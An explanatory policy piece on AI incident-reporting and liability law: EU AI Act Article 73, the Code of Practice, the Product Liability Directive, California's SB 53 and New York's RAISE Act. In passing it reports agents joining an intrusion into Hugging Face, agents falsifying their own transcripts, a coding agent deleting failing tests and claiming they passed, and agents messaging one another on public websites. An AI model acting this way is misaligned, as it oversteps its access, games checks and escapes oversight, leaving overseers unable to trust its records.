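According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", even if its investigation is unfinished. The final deadline runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

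| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---:|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

When someone dies, the provider must report the incident as soon as it suspects a causal relationship between its AI system and the death. Suppose a system that ranks emergency calls gives one call a low priority, and the caller dies. The provider hears of the incident on 3 March and begins to suspect its system on 5 March. It must report on 5 March. The deadline of 13 March, ten days after it heard of the incident, would matter only if it took longer to suspect the system. The first report can be incomplete.

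The deadlines depend on what "aware" means. An incident is serious only if the system led to the harm, so a provider that knows of the harm but not of its system's part in it can argue that the reporting period has not begun. OpenAI knew on 17 July that somebody had broken into Hugging Face, but did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July. A report made months after the event, as with the Medicare portal, could be on time under a rule like this if the developer had only just found out. The rule therefore helps little with effects that nobody is looking for.

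After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. Under the Commission's draft, such changes include updating software, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. The provider can still make an urgent repair, but the authorities get a chance to ask for a copy of the system first.

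Article 73 kept its original start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that Parliament and the Council postponed include those that determine which systems are high-risk. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) therefore treats the high-risk duties as not yet in effect. On that reading, the reporting duty has formally begun but applies to no systems until December 2027.

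The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office, a part of the Commission, responsible for most systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will report to the AI Office. The office can order a company to keep data, inspect its premises, ask staff for explanations and appoint independent auditors. The METR and Redwood investigators had no comparable powers and could examine only what OpenAI had agreed to.

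### Root causes under the Code of Practice

The Act sets separate rules for the largest general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets out how providers can meet this duty, and OpenAI has signed it.

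A company that follows the Code reports the chain of events and a root-cause analysis. The analysis describes which of the model's outputs led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed. The Code's deadlines for a first report range from two to 15 days, and the deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. If the five-day deadline applied to the Hugging Face intrusion and OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July.

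It is less clear whether the duty applied, because the Act generally excludes research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and the main model in the intrusion was unreleased. But agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, so OpenAI could not easily rely on this exclusion for the whole incident.

In August 2025, Ezell and colleagues criticised the EU for not describing, in the Code's third draft, how to conduct a root-cause analysis or what information to base it on. They contrast this with aviation, where investigators can use a standard classification that runs from pilot error up to the organisation's decisions.

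The final Code partly answers the criticism by listing what the analysis must cover, but it prescribes no method. A company does not have to test rival explanations or rerun the model with one factor changed, so its analysis could comply with the Code and still fail two of the five criteria for an adequate explanation. The Code's examples of contributing factors also don't mention training, so a company could describe the prompt and the failed safeguard in detail and say little about why the model was inclined to act as it did.

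### When a court presumes the cause

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. To get compensation, an injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

This is difficult when the company has the only log. The directive therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

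The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause that kind of damage.

In complex cases, the court also presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

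In a hypothetical example, a family buys an AI assistant that controls the heating in their home. While they are away in January, the heating goes off, a pipe bursts, and repairs cost €9,000. The thermostat's history shows that the command came from the assistant's account at 02:10. The family's phone app uses the same account, so one of them might have sent the command by mistake. The company's log would show whether the assistant or the app sent it, but the log is missing from the case.

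| Why the log is missing (invented) | What the family has to show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| The company has it but does not disclose it | A plausible claim | A defect |
| The assistant could not keep a log, although the law required one | The breach of the logging rule | A defect |
| No law required a log, and the company kept none | Excessive difficulty, and that a defect and a causal link are likely | A defect and a causal link |

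In the first case, the thermostat's history and a plumber's report should make the claim plausible. When the company does not disclose the log, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. A burst pipe is a typical result of heating that switches off in winter, so the court presumes the causal link too. The family no longer has to prove that the assistant sent the command, and the company has to prove either that the assistant was not defective or that something else caused the damage, for example by showing that the command came from a phone.

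The second case would help buyers of high-risk systems once Article 12 applies, and the directive's preamble mentions missing logging functions. A heating assistant for a private home is unlikely to be high-risk, so a family whose assistant never kept a log would probably have to rely on the third rule.

Suppose the remaining evidence makes it 70% probable that the assistant sent the command. Standards of proof differ between countries, and a court that normally expects near certainty would reject the claim. Under the third rule, 70% could be enough, although the directive does not define "likely" as a percentage.

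The family's position is weaker if the log never existed than if the company has it but does not disclose it. A company with no duty to log might therefore conclude that recording little is safer. The third rule reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

The family can win without anyone finding out why the heating went off. The presumption determines who pays, but an engineer who wants to prevent another burst pipe still has to find the cause.

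The directive also covers only some kinds of damage. Private individuals can claim under it for injury, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss of data they do not use professionally. A company could not claim under it for a shared folder that an agent had deleted. A customer who paid a late fee because of a chatbot's mistake could not claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses.

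### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, but both laws define incidents in terms of much larger dangers than the EU does.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for a report | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
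| Independent audit | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

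The last category comes closest to the problem of unreliable records. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified entries in their own transcripts, in a test designed to measure hacking ability and not deception. The law also covers models that a developer uses only internally, so it would not matter that the main model was unreleased. But the developer is the first to judge, using its own records, whether the false entries made a catastrophe more likely. The entries the investigators found were small and obvious, and a developer could reasonably deny that they did.

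An independent auditor could check such judgements. California's legislators removed a requirement for annual third-party audits from SB 53, which now requires large developers only to publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments.

### Auditability as a voluntary principle

Auditability also appears in the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped write. A companion report on AI agents lists auditability among ten principles for managing risk. Another is traceable identity, which would make it easier to find out whose agent was responsible for an effect.

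The consensus describes itself as "not a policy document", and a company that ignores the principle faces no penalty under it. But the principle does not depend on a legal category such as "high-risk", so an operator could apply it to an ordinary office agent, which the logging rules of the AI Act would probably not cover. The companion report acknowledges that some of the ten principles are better established than others, and that practice is less mature for groups of agents than for single ones.

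### Effects that nobody has to report

An effect that the AI Act does not cover may still be reportable under a law that is not about AI. If an agent copies customers' personal data to the wrong place, EU data protection law usually gives the company 72 hours to notify the authority. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have also had to give warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a flaw in their product (Mondaq, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). If OpenAI's agents had exploited JFrog's package software in October instead of July, JFrog would probably have had to report it.

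Many unaccounted effects fall outside all of these duties. The programming agent that deleted two failing tests and reported that all tests passed caused no injury, data breach or catastrophic risk. None of these laws requires a report merely because a record differs from what happened.

In one public example, the "wiki incident", OpenAI confirmed on 5 September 2026 that its agents had written messages to one another on several public websites, including a disused German-language wiki. Hennis finds that the incident fits none of the four harms in the AI Act, though he notes that this is his inference and not a regulator's ruling.

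OpenAI nevertheless filed a serious incident report with the Commission. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Commission did not say which provision the report came under or when it arrived. He suggests that the Code makes such reports easier to file because it states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Code, companies should also consider "near misses", which the Act does not mention, when they reassess risks. But they can keep this information internal unless a serious incident follows.

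Effects spread over a population are even harder to fit into these laws. If pricing software at hundreds of petrol stations adds a cent per litre, there may be no malfunction and no date on which an incident happened. The same is true when language models change how scientists write. Very large online platforms are a partial exception, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to assess their systemic risks every year and pay for an independent audit. Petrol stations and scientists have no such duty.

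The remaining group consists of effects that nobody has noticed or traced to a system. Some may be serious enough to report, but the deadline begins only when a company becomes aware of the effect.
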